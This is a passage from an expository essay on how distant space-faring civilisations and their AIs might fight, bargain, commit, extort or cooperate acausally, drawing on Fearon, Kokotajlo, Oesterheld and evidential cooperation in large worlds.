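where *C* is what the war costs the attacker. With a 60% chance of winning and half the galaxy destroyed, the war has to cost less than 30% of the galaxy's value. Defenders can raise *s* deliberately, and Sandberg includes such scorched-earth strategies among the things that could prevent war. A civilisation that expects to lose a galaxy might spend its matter on weapons or throw it into a black hole. This threat works against an attacker that wants the resources for itself, but it wouldn't deter one that only wants to stop the defenders from using them.

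Racing to settle empty space first could also waste resources. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers who launch "seeds", craft that each found a new settlement, in a region where the first to arrive at a star keeps it. Let *N* be the number of seeds a settlement launches and *A* the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. Each settlement then leaves

*G* = *N* / *A*

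successors on average. If *G* is above one at the front, some settlers can give up part of that growth for speed, for instance by launching sooner, and their descendants pull ahead. This continues until *G* is exactly one. Every settlement at the front may then build and launch an enormous number of craft just to replace itself, and any that keeps more for other purposes falls behind.

Hanson's result holds only if settlers have varied aims, are free to act on them and compete over many generations. *Space races* contrasts his short hops between settlements with long-range launches, which allow far fewer generations of selection. Covering 500 million light years takes 50 million generations in hops of 10 light years, but only 50 in hops of 10 million light years. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) also says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

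It isn't clear how much of the interior would suffer. In a 1998 email exchange, Wei Dai asked Hanson whether the pressure to race would apply only at the borders, leaving the regions behind almost untouched. Hanson doubted they would stay that way for long but said someone would have to work out a model. In his paper, he predicts that the wave could leave large amounts of unused resources behind it.

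If defence is so strong that nobody can retake a galaxy, the first civilisation to settle it keeps it for good. Wiblin, retelling Millidge's analysis, expects war to waste few of the universe's resources for this reason, but permanent ownership also gives each side more to gain by arriving first. Raising a craft's speed from 50% to 51% of light speed takes about 5% more energy and, in the example above, wins 5 million light years of territory. The rival has the same reason to speed up, and if both do, the border stays where it was and both have used more energy.

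### Weapons that distance can't stop

All of this assumes that a civilisation can survive by spreading out, but that might not protect it from a few hypothetical weapons that would also spread. The most extreme is vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a small region could in theory drop into a more stable state and form a bubble that grows at nearly the speed of light and destroys all matter it reaches. Nobody would see it coming, and neither dodging nor shielding would help.

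A vacuum decay bubble that started at Earth now could eventually reach the whole affectable universe, which contains 20 billion galaxies. 80,000 Hours quotes Sandberg as calling vacuum decay "only a local problem" because the expansion of space would stop a bubble from spreading further than that.

Calculations suggest that vacuum decay is extremely unlikely to start by itself. Cosmic rays have been colliding at much higher energies than any human accelerator reaches, apparently without setting it off. This is evidence that today's experiments are safe, but weaker evidence about what a civilisation could do deliberately with the energy of a star. Vacuum decay would be useless for conquest, since it would destroy both the attacker and the territory the attacker wanted. It would appeal only to someone who wanted to destroy everything or was prepared to threaten to do so.

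### One reckless actor among billions

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), a PhD student argues that somebody will eventually use a weapon of this kind. Settling other stars protects people from local disasters, such as an asteroid impact, but each new settlement is also another place where someone could start a disaster that nobody can contain. If *N* independent settlements each have a chance *p* per century of doing so, the chance that at least one has done it after *t* centuries is

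1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*)

If *p* is one in a trillion, a single settlement has a one in 100 million chance of causing the disaster over a million years. A million settlements together have about a 1% chance over the same period. With 100 billion settlements, the chance is 63% after a thousand years and practically 100% after a million. For 100 billion settlements to have even odds of lasting a billion years, *p* would need to be below about one in 10^18.

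The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that such a weapon is possible. The student guesses that there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible. If physics rules it out, having more settlements doesn't increase this risk. The student also lists self-replicating machines and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Civilisations might be able to contain both, so these risks may not build up in the same way. The original argument also assumed that attack would eventually defeat any defence, but the student now thinks that defence has the advantage in space.

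Another assumption is that the settlements decide independently. If copies of one AI run them all, they would share any flaws and may all refuse for the same reason, so 100 billion settlements would behave more like one.

The risk must also not fall too fast. If the combined risk across all the settlements starts at about 10% per century and halves every century, the total chance of disaster is only about 18%, however long they last. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that in his historical data the risk of collapse stays roughly constant as a civilisation ages. That gives no reason to expect the risk to fall automatically, though past civilisations were very different from settlements run by AI.

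Even if the disaster is certain, it may happen late or far away. A bubble that starts a billion light years from Earth takes at least a billion years to arrive, and one that starts far enough away never arrives. People could live well for a very long time before one reached them.

Aliens make the problem harder because people can't limit how many of them there are or what they do. The student says that if aliens exist, "there is no long-term future", and wants a ban on interstellar travel until someone has worked out how to govern it. But staying at home wouldn't protect Earth from a bubble created by aliens, so the case for a ban is strongest if we are alone.

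### What fighting would mean for suffering

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that space settlers would diverge into different species and cultures with good reason to fear each other. In Torres's view, no government could keep the peace over the distances between them, and deterrence wouldn't keep it either. Torres expected frequent, catastrophic wars and enormous suffering, and concluded that people should put off colonising space for as long as possible.

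Torres thinks the distance between civilisations makes peace impossible to enforce, while Millidge thinks it means conquest would take too many resources. Both could be right, in which case civilisations would have no common ruler but would still rarely fight. Torres's argument is stronger within a galaxy, where neighbours may be only a few light years apart and Millidge accepts that attack and defence are more evenly balanced. It would be stronger still if weapons like vacuum decay were possible.

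War might also start over suffering. Sandberg imagines a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering and has a neighbour that creates some. The first civilisation would have a reason to destroy the neighbour's resources, even if it gained nothing and the neighbour insisted that life there was good on average. Millidge accepts that attackers who don't mind using up their own resources could keep up a bombardment almost indefinitely. Wiblin replies that they could probably get what they want with fewer resources through negotiation or trade.

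How much suffering a war would cause depends on who lives in the galaxies and how they die. A laser that vaporises a habitat kills its inhabitants almost instantly, so the worst suffering might come from long sieges or from whatever each side did to its own people to win. Even rare wars could harm a huge number of people. If the 130 contested galaxies in the earlier example each had 100 billion stars, with as many people around every star as now live on Earth, about 10^23 people would live in the war zone, nearly a trillion times as many as have ever lived.

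## Bargaining, threats and commitments

A war over the contested galaxies would destroy some of what both sides were fighting for, so two rational civilisations should want to settle without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states on Earth so often fail to do this. The usual explanations, such as that each side expects to gain more than it loses, show why a state might find war attractive, but not why the two sides can't agree in advance on something close to the war's likely result and avoid the losses from fighting.

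Suppose two civilisations, A and B, want the same galaxies, which are worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and the war destroys 30% of the galaxies' value. On average, fighting gives A 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and B 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives A more than 0.42 and leaves B more than 0.28, which means A's share must be between 0.42 and 0.72. This is the bargaining range, and its width of 0.30 equals the share of the value that war would destroy.

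A range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is guaranteed only if they can divide the prize and neither likes gambling. Galaxies are easy to divide. The second condition is less certain, because an AI whose goal required two-thirds of the prize would rather take a 60% chance of winning a war than a guaranteed half.

### Secrets and bluffs

Even when some settlements would leave both sides better off than war, the two sides may not find one. Suppose war would destroy 30% of what they are dividing, and A and B each think they have a 75% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.525 of the original total from war (0.75 × 0.7), and no division gives both of them that much. In general, no division is acceptable to both when their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share the war destroys. With *s* = 0.3 the limit is about 1.43, so they would have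 to be very optimistic. If war destroyed only 5%, the limit would be about 1.05, and a small disagreement could be enough to rule out a settlement.

Two rational parties with the same information should make the same estimate, so Fearon traces these disagreements to secrets. Sharing the secrets would bring the range back into view, but each side also has a reason to bluff. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak, and a 20% chance that B has a hidden weapon that raises its chance of winning from 40% to 60%. A weak B would settle for 0.28, while a strong one would want 0.42. A could demand 0.58, which B would accept either way. If A demands 0.72 instead, a weak B accepts, but a strong one fights, and A then gets 0.28 on average. The tougher demand is worth

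0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.63

so A makes it and accepts a one in five chance of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same.

Fearon finds this pattern in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more about both armies than Russia did, but the Russians had no reason to believe its claims. To convince an opponent, a civilisation would have to do something a weaker one wouldn't dare, such as moving a fleet up to the border, and this might start the war it was trying to prevent.

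### Promises that might not hold

Two civilisations that hide nothing from each other could still fight if one of them is becoming stronger. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war today but knows that this will fall to 10%. War destroys 30% of the prize, and a tenth of the prize's value comes before the change in power and the rest after. If the whole prize is worth 1, fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to A. To keep the peace, B could let A have everything until the change, which is worth 0.1. After that, war would be worth only 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.063 to A, and B would have no reason to leave A more than that. Peace is therefore worth about 0.16 to A, so A attacks. B would promise A a larger share later to avoid the war, but nothing would make B keep the promise.

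This problem is worse for civilisations that expect to last for billions of years, since almost all the value of a galaxy lies in the future. Galaxies that B hands over today compensate A only if A can still hold them when B is stronger, so an advantage for defenders makes this kind of war less likely. A ceiling on technology would also help by limiting how far one side could pull ahead.

Powell (2006) attributes wars over first-strike advantages to the same difficulty in making credible promises. If whoever attacks first wins 80% of the time, each side expects to get 0.56 of the disputed good by attacking first, and no division can give both sides that much. Peace would require each side to trust the other not to attack first, as in the Hobbesian trap.

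In some disputes, the prize seems impossible to divide. Fearon's example is the quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to war between France and Prussia in 1870. He doubts that many disputes are like this, because one side can give way in return for something else, or the two can draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. In the running example, a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.57 is better than war for both sides. Powell argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible. The harder part is getting the loser of the lottery to accept the result, since it could still fight.

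### What AI could fix and distance would undo

Advanced AI might remove some of these causes of war. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that AIs could bind themselves by handing decisions to agents whose instructions others can inspect. An agent might promise to cooperate only with agents that have made the same promise, and the other side could read its code to confirm this. Two civilisations could also build an enforcer together, check every part of it, and give it enough weapons to punish whoever broke the treaty.

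The effect of distance depends on where the relevant facts are:

| Cause of war | What AI might offer | What distance restores |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets about strength | Mutual inspection of programs and forces | Reports from far behind the border are out of date when they arrive |
| Promises that might not hold | Readable code and a jointly built enforcer | A distant centre can rearm before the enforcer learns of it |
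| A prize that allows no division | A lottery run by a program that both have checked | Distant settlements of the losing side may reject the result |

The remedies could work well at the border, where an enforcer could respond at once. But if the centre of B's territory were 250 million light years away, B could prepare an overwhelming fleet there long before the enforcer saw anything. To prevent this, the enforcer would need branches throughout both territories, and each side would have as much reason to refuse them as to refuse armed inspectors. Reading B's code has a similar weakness, because A also has to know that B's distant fleets are running the program it has read.

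Better information wouldn't stop A and B from spending resources to improve their bargaining positions. In *Game Over*, the legal scholar Eidenmüller (2024) thinks human negotiators who use AI could normally come to agree quickly in the middle of a visible bargaining range, but he expects skilled negotiators to shift the range in their favour. If B built enough weapons to raise its chance of winning from 40% to 50%, the middle of the range would move from 0.57 for A to 0.50. A would have the same reason to build weapons, so both could waste resources as they would in a race for empty space.

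### Merging two sets of goals

A and B could avoid dividing the galaxies by handing them to a new AI whose goal is a compromise between theirs. In the simplest version, it tries to maximise

*U* = *wU*_A + (1 − *w*)*U*_B

where *U*_A and *U*_B measure how well things go by each side's values, and the weight *w* reflects A's bargaining power. This is one way to carry out the "values handshake" proposed in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*.

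Merging can make both sides better off than an equal split. Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing equal numbers of two kinds of galaxy. The first kind is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If they split each kind equally, each side gets 2 for every pair of galaxies. A merged AI that gave both sides' values roughly equal weight would use each galaxy for the side that values it more, and each side would get 3. Trade could achieve the same result, but a merged AI would not have to guard a border or renegotiate a treaty.

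A carelessly chosen formula could be disastrous for one side, though. If every galaxy is worth the same to both and *w* is 0.6, the AI maximises *U* by using every galaxy for A, and B gets nothing. If value instead rises logarithmically with the number of galaxies a side has, so that each extra one matters less, A gets 60% and B gets 40%. The two sides therefore have to agree on how to measure each other's satisfaction as well as on the weights.

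This gives both of them a reason to lie about what they care about. If A doubles its stated value for everything, this has the same effect as doubling its weight relative to B's. Measuring each side's values on a scale from its worst outcome to its best prevents this, but A could still misreport which outcomes are worst and best. To check, B would need to inspect the programs that actually make A's decisions, and might have to understand them better than people understand any large AI system today.

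Each side must also verify that the new AI has the agreed goal and no hidden instructions, which is easier if they build it together. Checking that the other side has handed over everything is the hardest part. If A secretly kept one galaxy with a copy of its old AI, A could wait until B had disarmed and then start expanding again. Distant territory is hard to inspect, so a merger would be most credible if it covered only the contested galaxies and each side kept its own interior.

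### When each side abhors the other's values

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) describes aliens called the Babyeaters, who eat their own conscious children and regard this as deeply moral. The "Babyeater's dilemma" is a thought experiment about whether to compromise with civilisations whose values clash with ours. In it, ten civilisations each control one world and care equally about what happens on all ten. Each rates a world run by its own values at 10 and a world run by anyone else's at 1. They could instead all run their worlds by a compromise that everyone rates at 3 per world. Each civilisation would then count a total of 30, compared with 19 (10 + 9) if they all followed their own values.

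In the original version, the civilisations can't contact each other, but the totals are the same if they negotiate. With only two civilisations, the total would be 11 without a compromise and 6 with one, so they should leave each other alone. Compromise gives a higher total only when there are at least five civilisations.

A rating of 1 still means mild approval, which is hardly how most people would feel about the Babyeaters. The example of A and B can show what happens when the dislike is real. Suppose that each side loses *k* for every unit of the prize the other controls. War is then worth 0.42 − 0.28*k* to A and 0.28 − 0.42*k* to B. Both prefer a division to war only if A's share is between

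(0.42 + 0.72*k*) / (1 + *k*) and (0.72 + 0.42*k*) / (1 + *k*)

At *k* = 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.52 and 0.62, and at *k* = 1 to a single point. Above *k* = 1, there is no range. Each side then minds the other's use of a galaxy more than it values using one itself, so the destruction caused by war is no longer a waste and Fearon's argument fails.

A shared set of rules for every galaxy might still prevent war. Suppose, as in the thought experiment, that both sides could accept a compromise worth 30% of what each would get from the whole prize. At *k* = 1, the compromise is worth 0.3 to each side, while war is worth 0.14 to A and −0.14 to B. Mutual disgust therefore makes territory harder to divide, but gives both sides more reason to agree on bans that apply everywhere.

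There may be no such compromise. The Babyeaters might agree to eat only young that never become conscious, but the sacrifice would have no value to them if they think it counts only when the children are conscious. It would also be harder to check that each side was following the rules than that it was respecting a border, because the rules would apply deep inside each territory.

### The race to commit

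Even civilisations that don't mind each other's values may disagree about where in the bargaining range to settle, and whoever commits first gets almost the whole range. If B first binds itself to accept nothing below 0.57, A has to choose between a share of 0.43 and a war worth 0.42 to it, so it accepts the share. If A instead binds itself first to demand 0.71, B gets only 0.29.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw away their steering wheels, they crash. Likewise, if A and B make their demands of 0.71 and 0.57 without knowing of each other's, they fight because the demands add up to 1.28. Kokotajlo argues that agents who choose only by expected consequences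 will feel pressure to commit early, before they have thought carefully.

DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before either finds out. That delay might be short on Earth, but for two civilisations *L* light years apart it is at least *L* years, so one side can be sure that the other will learn of its commitment in time only if it commits more than *L* years earlier. With 250 million light years between their centres, two civilisations could make conflicting commitments 200 million years apart, each without knowing about the other's.

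They could also make the mistake long before they meet. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The two solutions agree in the running example, where both give A 0.57. But suppose B has no use for more than 40% of the prize, which lowers the value of war to B from 0.28 to 0.16. Nash then gives B 37%, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives it 31%. If B insists on the Nash solution and A on Kalai-Smorodinsky, they fight over 6% of the prize, each believing that the other is demanding more than its fair share.

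Kokotajlo considers the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among humans. He replies that an AI could make a lifelong commitment just by changing its code, and that it might not expect to meet enough other powerful agents for its reputation to matter. The point about reputation applies well to civilisations that rarely meet others. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, and hopes that any AI capable of great harm would be too sensible to rush into one.

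A civilisation could promise to drop its demand if the other side's proved incompatible, but DiGiovanni notes that anyone who expected this would demand more. A reader responding to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests another policy, which makes greed unprofitable without destroying everything. Suppose B thinks that 0.63 is fair for A, and A demands 0.69. If B refuses 23% of the time, A can expect slightly less than 0.63 on average, so it gains nothing by asking for more, and they still avoid war 77% of the time. DiGiovanni replies that A might have committed itself earlier, when it expected B to follow some other policy. This objection is especially strong for civilisations that haven't met, because they have to guess each other's policies.

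The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence) proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might stop a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster.

### Extortion

In extortion, one side threatens to do something it would otherwise have no reason to do, because the other side would hate it. If B cares a great deal about suffering, A could threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless B hands over some galaxies. Suppose A demands galaxies worth 0.10, carrying out the threat would cost A 0.02, and B gives in with probability *q*. The threat is profitable if

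0.10*q* > 0.02(1 − *q*)

which is true whenever *q* is above one in six. Making the threat would therefore be worthwhile even if B usually refused.

Strong defences wouldn't protect B, since A could create the suffering deep inside its own territory. Distance does make extortion less convenient for A, because B might not learn for 250 million years whether A had carried out the threat or stopped after B complied. A reputation for never giving in would protect B better, but only against civilisations that learned of it before binding themselves to carry out their threats. Giving in to extortion is also hard to define, since any civilisation that bargains when war is possible is responding to a threat of some kind.

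### Surrogate goals and simulated wars

Since no known method reliably prevents threats, some researchers have looked for ways to make them less harmful when they fail. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed one such method in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" the following year. B gives its successor an extra goal that nobody else has reason to care about, such as preventing anyone from making gold cubes. The successor responds to a threat to make gold cubes exactly as B would have responded to a threat to create suffering. If threatening to make cubes takes A slightly fewer resources, A will do that instead.

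Suppose B gives in to 70% of threats and considers a carried-out threat to create suffering as bad as losing half the prize. For each threat, B then loses an average of 0.07 of the prize in galaxies, plus the equivalent of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 from the threats A carries out. With the surrogate goal, B still loses the 0.07 but not the 0.15, because A creates useless gold instead of suffering. A does at least as well as before, so it has no reason to object.

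A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed the first formal model of safe Pareto improvements, in which people give new instructions to representatives who negotiate for them. The parties don't need to agree on what is fair. Another kind is replacing a real war with a simulated one. A and B make the same demands as before, but if they can't agree, they run a simulation and the winner takes the whole undamaged prize. A then expects 0.60 instead of 0.42, and B expects 0.40 instead of 0.28. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

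It is essential that the simulation scheme doesn't change what the two sides demand. Once a failed negotiation leads only to a simulation, neither side has much reason to compromise. If A raises its demands because it expects a simulation, and B then refuses to take part, they may fight a real war that they would otherwise have avoided. DiGiovanni describes two possible safeguards. Under "participation independence", A demands what it would have demanded if B had not joined the scheme. Under "foreknowledge independence", A demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that B wouldn't join. An AI that demands 60% whether or not B joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that B wouldn't, meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled which one is needed.

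The parties might also prefer different schemes and end up bargaining over which to use. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution. Under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each has its own reason to join a scheme that leaves nobody worse off than if they had given in completely. To join safely, however, each agent must be able to verify how the other would have responded to a different choice, which requires reading the other's program and not just watching its behaviour.

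DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, though he worries that hasty early commitments could rule them out. His expectation seems more plausible for AIs that run in neighbouring data centres than for civilisations that have never met. To simulate a war accurately, both sides would have to reveal secret weapons that they might need if the agreement failed. The loser of the simulation would be left with nothing, whereas a real war would still be worth 0.42 to A or 0.28 to B, so the loser would have good reason to fight unless something forced it to accept the result.

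In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that others can verify only after the event, the kind that distant civilisations could most easily make. They show that in some settings even determining whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is computationally hard.

Surrogate goals need less cooperation, since B can adopt one before it meets anyone. But A still has to learn about the goal, understand it and believe that B's successor cares about gold cubes. If A had committed itself before learning about the goal, it would still threaten to create suffering.

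## Cooperation without contact

Surrogate goals and treaties work only if each side learns something about the other, even if the information arrives late. Most civilisations in a very large universe could never learn anything about each other, because the expansion of space prevents any signal from travelling between them. Some decision theorists argue that they could still cooperate, with each giving up a little to advance the other's goals and both ending up better off.

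### A dilemma against a near copy

Suppose you are in a room with a button that costs you $1 to press and gives $5 to a near copy of you, who has your memories and habits of thought. The copy is in another room and faces the same choice. Neither of you will ever find out what the other did, and each of you cares only about your own money. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the copy does, you are $1 better off if you don't press. But you each gain $4 if you both press, and nothing if neither of you does.

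According to causal decision theory, you should judge an act only by what it causes. Pressing your button can't change what happens in the other room, so you should keep your dollar. Under evidential decision theory, you should press, because what matters is what your act is evidence for. A near copy will almost certainly do whatever you do, so you should expect $5 if you press and nothing if you don't.

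The same reasoning can apply to someone less like you. Let *c* be the cost of cooperating and *b* the value to you of the other's cooperation. Let *d* be the amount by which your own cooperation raises the probability, as you see it, that the other cooperates. On evidential decision theory, you should cooperate when

*d* × *b* > *c*

With *c* = 1 and *b* = 5, *d* has to be above 0.2 for pressing to be worthwhile. If you think there is a 60% chance that the other person will press if you do and a 30% chance if you don't, *d* is 0.3, and pressing leaves you 50 cents better off on average. If the other person is 95% likely to press whatever you do, *d* is zero and you have no reason to press. A causal decision theorist counts only the effects of pressing, and so treats *d* as zero even when the other person is a perfect copy.

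Douglas Hofstadter, who called this kind of cooperation "superrationality", tried a similar game on 20 friends and colleagues in 1983. Fourteen of them defected. Some of the six who cooperated did so for other reasons. One didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

### From one copy to a very large universe

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applied Hofstadter's idea to aliens. Several theories in physics imply that the universe is much larger than the part we can see, and the simplest popular model has infinite space. Such a universe should contain a vast number of civilisations, some of which reason about this problem much as we do. They can't send us anything, but they can shape their own regions in ways that we would value, and we can do the same for them.

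Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. Further effort there could achieve either 1 unit of good by that person's values or 100 units by the values of others, who also care about art, science and happy societies. Somewhere else, a lover of art lives in a world full of art and could relieve a great deal of suffering with little effort. If each helps the other's goals, both get far more of what they value than if each pursues only their own.

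Civilisations that cooperate without contact gain only if they care what happens in places they will never see. In a comment on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* on the website LessWrong, a reader suspects that many people doubt the argument because they don't care much about distant events. The person replying accepts that this would limit the argument's practical importance.

A civilisation can cooperate by helping one civilisation and receiving help from another. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) describes three agents who think alike. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. No two of them can help each other, but if all three give, A gets $7, B gets $4 and C gets $5. A's decision to give is evidence that C will give too. Nobody has to check what the others did, so the delays that make treaties hard to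 enforce don't matter.

We should expect little correlation between our choice and any particular alien's. Oesterheld replies that small correlations add up. If our cooperation makes each of a billion civilisations one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more of them to do so.

But selfishness is also evidence about a huge number of civilisations. If you keep everything for your own values, others who share those values will probably do so too, which is good news for you. Nguyen and Aldred include this in a model with a million agents, 1% of whom share your values. Each agent can produce $1 for its own values or $3 to be spread evenly across everyone's. Your choice makes each agent who shares your values 0.002 more likely to choose the same way. The result depends on how much it does so for the other 99%:

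| Increase in probability for agents with other values | Expected value to you if you keep | Expected value to you if you share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $21 | $60 |
| 0.001 (Nguyen and Aldred's figure) | $21 | $30 |
| 0.0005 | $21 | $15 |
| 0.0001 | $21 | $4 |

If every correlation were a tenth as strong and there were ten times as many agents, all these totals would stay the same. In a large population, therefore, the strength of the correlations hardly matters, but the ratio between them does. Let *r* be your correlation with agents who have other values divided by your correlation with those who share yours. If those who share your values are a small minority, you should cooperate when

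*r* × *b* > *c*

This is the two-player condition with *r* in place of *d*. In the model, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, so *r* must exceed about a third. If *b* were 5, the threshold would be a fifth. A large universe thus makes weak correlations enough, but it doesn't guarantee that cooperation is worthwhile. Agents who share your values may also resemble you in other ways, which would make *r* less than 1.

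### How much weight to give other values

On this argument, a civilisation should give some weight to the values of others only if they cooperate in this way. In the simple model, a benefit to another cooperator's values counts *r* times as much as an equal benefit to its own values. If *r* is one half, a civilisation should help other cooperators whenever they gain more than twice what it gives up.

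Oesterheld goes further and argues that all cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, with no extra weight for their own. Suppose two cooperators in similar positions often have to choose between 10 units for themselves and 11 for the other. If both slightly favour themselves, they both end up with 10 when they could have had 11. Giving the other 11 is therefore better if their choices are closely correlated, but with weaker correlation it may be better to keep the 10.

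The civilisations also need a common scale for measuring different values, as they would if they merged their goals in a single AI. Because they don't communicate, none can exaggerate to gain a larger share, but each has to guess which scale the others will use. Oesterheld favours adjusting the scales so that every set of values varies by the same amount across the possible outcomes.

People know too little about aliens to calculate such a sum, so the practical advice is general. Oesterheld recommends promoting moral reflection, tolerance of different values and ordinary cooperation, and making sure that our descendants, who should know more, take up the idea, now usually called "evidential cooperation in large worlds" (ECL). *Implications of ECL* (Finnveden, 2023) adds that people should care more about what other humans and evolved aliens want for the universe as a whole. If many civilisations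 settled on similar compromises, the result might resemble the cosmic norms Bostrom describes.

Nguyen and Aldred's *ECL potential objections and FAQ* gives two estimates of how much evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) matters. Finnveden thinks ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to work on AI systems that benefit other values. Oesterheld thinks acting on ECL is worth as much to him as multiplying by 1.5 to 5 both his own resources and those of like-minded agents whose choices correlate strongly with his. Both estimates are personal judgements. The Center on Long-Term Risk has published much of the work on ECL, but its *Overview* describes the subject as "not currently one of our research priorities".

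### Acausal trade

In acausal trade, each civilisation predicts what the other would do in response to its own policy, and helps only if it expects help in return. These predictions replace the messages exchanged in an ordinary deal. Two civilisations that think in completely different ways could trade like this if each understood the other well enough to make the predictions. Evidential cooperation requires the two to reason alike, but not to predict each other in detail.

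The predictions can be circular, because A has to predict B to decide what to do, but B's choice depends on its prediction of A. In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues showed that programs that can read each other's code can sometimes avoid this problem. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and two such programs can both find the proof.

Civilisations that have never been in contact don't have each other's code, though. They would have to work out from physics and evolution which civilisations probably exist and how those would behave, and a small mistake could lead a civilisation to help another that gives nothing back. Oesterheld notes that people usually discuss acausal trade only for superintelligent AIs, but he thinks humans can already act on evidential cooperation.

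### The dispute over decision theory

Most of the argument fails if causal decision theory is right. In Newcomb's problem, the best-known test case, you can take a closed box either alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only the closed box. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% would take both boxes and 20% only one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

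Critics object that evidential reasoning favours actions that are signs of a good outcome, even if they don't help cause it. Suppose smoking were harmless, but one gene caused both cancer and a desire to smoke. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the gene, even though abstaining wouldn't protect you from cancer. Defenders usually reply that the gene affects your choice through the desire, so once you have noticed the desire, smoking is no further evidence of the gene. Oesterheld adds that two similar reasoners are correlated in a different way, because both are working through the same problem by the same method.

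Defenders of evidential reasoning also point to cases where causal decision theory seems to lose money predictably. In a case by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy at most one. She has put $3 in each box she predicted you wouldn't buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. At least one box must contain money, so whatever you believe about her prediction, one of them seems worth at least $1.50. Causal decision theory tells you to buy it, but anyone who does loses 25 cents on average.

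No experiment can show which theory is correct, because the theories differ on what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Researchers can test which theory a language model follows when it reasons about such problems, but not whether its reasoning is correct.

William MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is right should usually follow evidential decision theory, because more is at stake if it is right. In the model with a million agents, sharing costs you about $1 if causal decision theory is right and gains you about $9 if evidential decision theory is. If you compare those amounts directly, you should share if you think evidential decision theory has at least about a 9% chance of being right. With ten times as many agents and the same correlations, a chance of about 1% would be enough.

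A large enough population would outweigh almost any doubt, which makes the argument hard to reject but also suspicious. Nguyen and Aldred accept this objection from anyone who is nearly certain that causal decision theory is right, but they don't think the evidence justifies that certainty.

Causal decision theory allows cooperation in some cases. If someone is going to copy you tonight, you can commit today to cooperating with your copies, and your commitment will cause them to cooperate too. Civilisations that evolved separately from ours are not copies of us, so this gives us no reason to cooperate with them.

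### How similar alien reasoning might be

Nobody has observed how an alien reasons, so any value for *r* is a guess. Nguyen and Aldred expect successful agents to tend to converge on similar ways of thinking, though they accept that this is contested. Even if most civilisations never consider evidential cooperation, the argument can still apply to the minority that do.

Some civilisations may tend to do the opposite of what we do, so that our cooperation makes theirs less likely. Oesterheld argues that this can't be the general pattern in a large population, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

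Learning more about aliens could also weaken the case for cooperation. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting such games tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own choice then gives you almost no new evidence about theirs, so *d* falls close to zero. If the postal worker tells everyone what the others will do, everyone has reason to defect, even though they would all have done better without this information.

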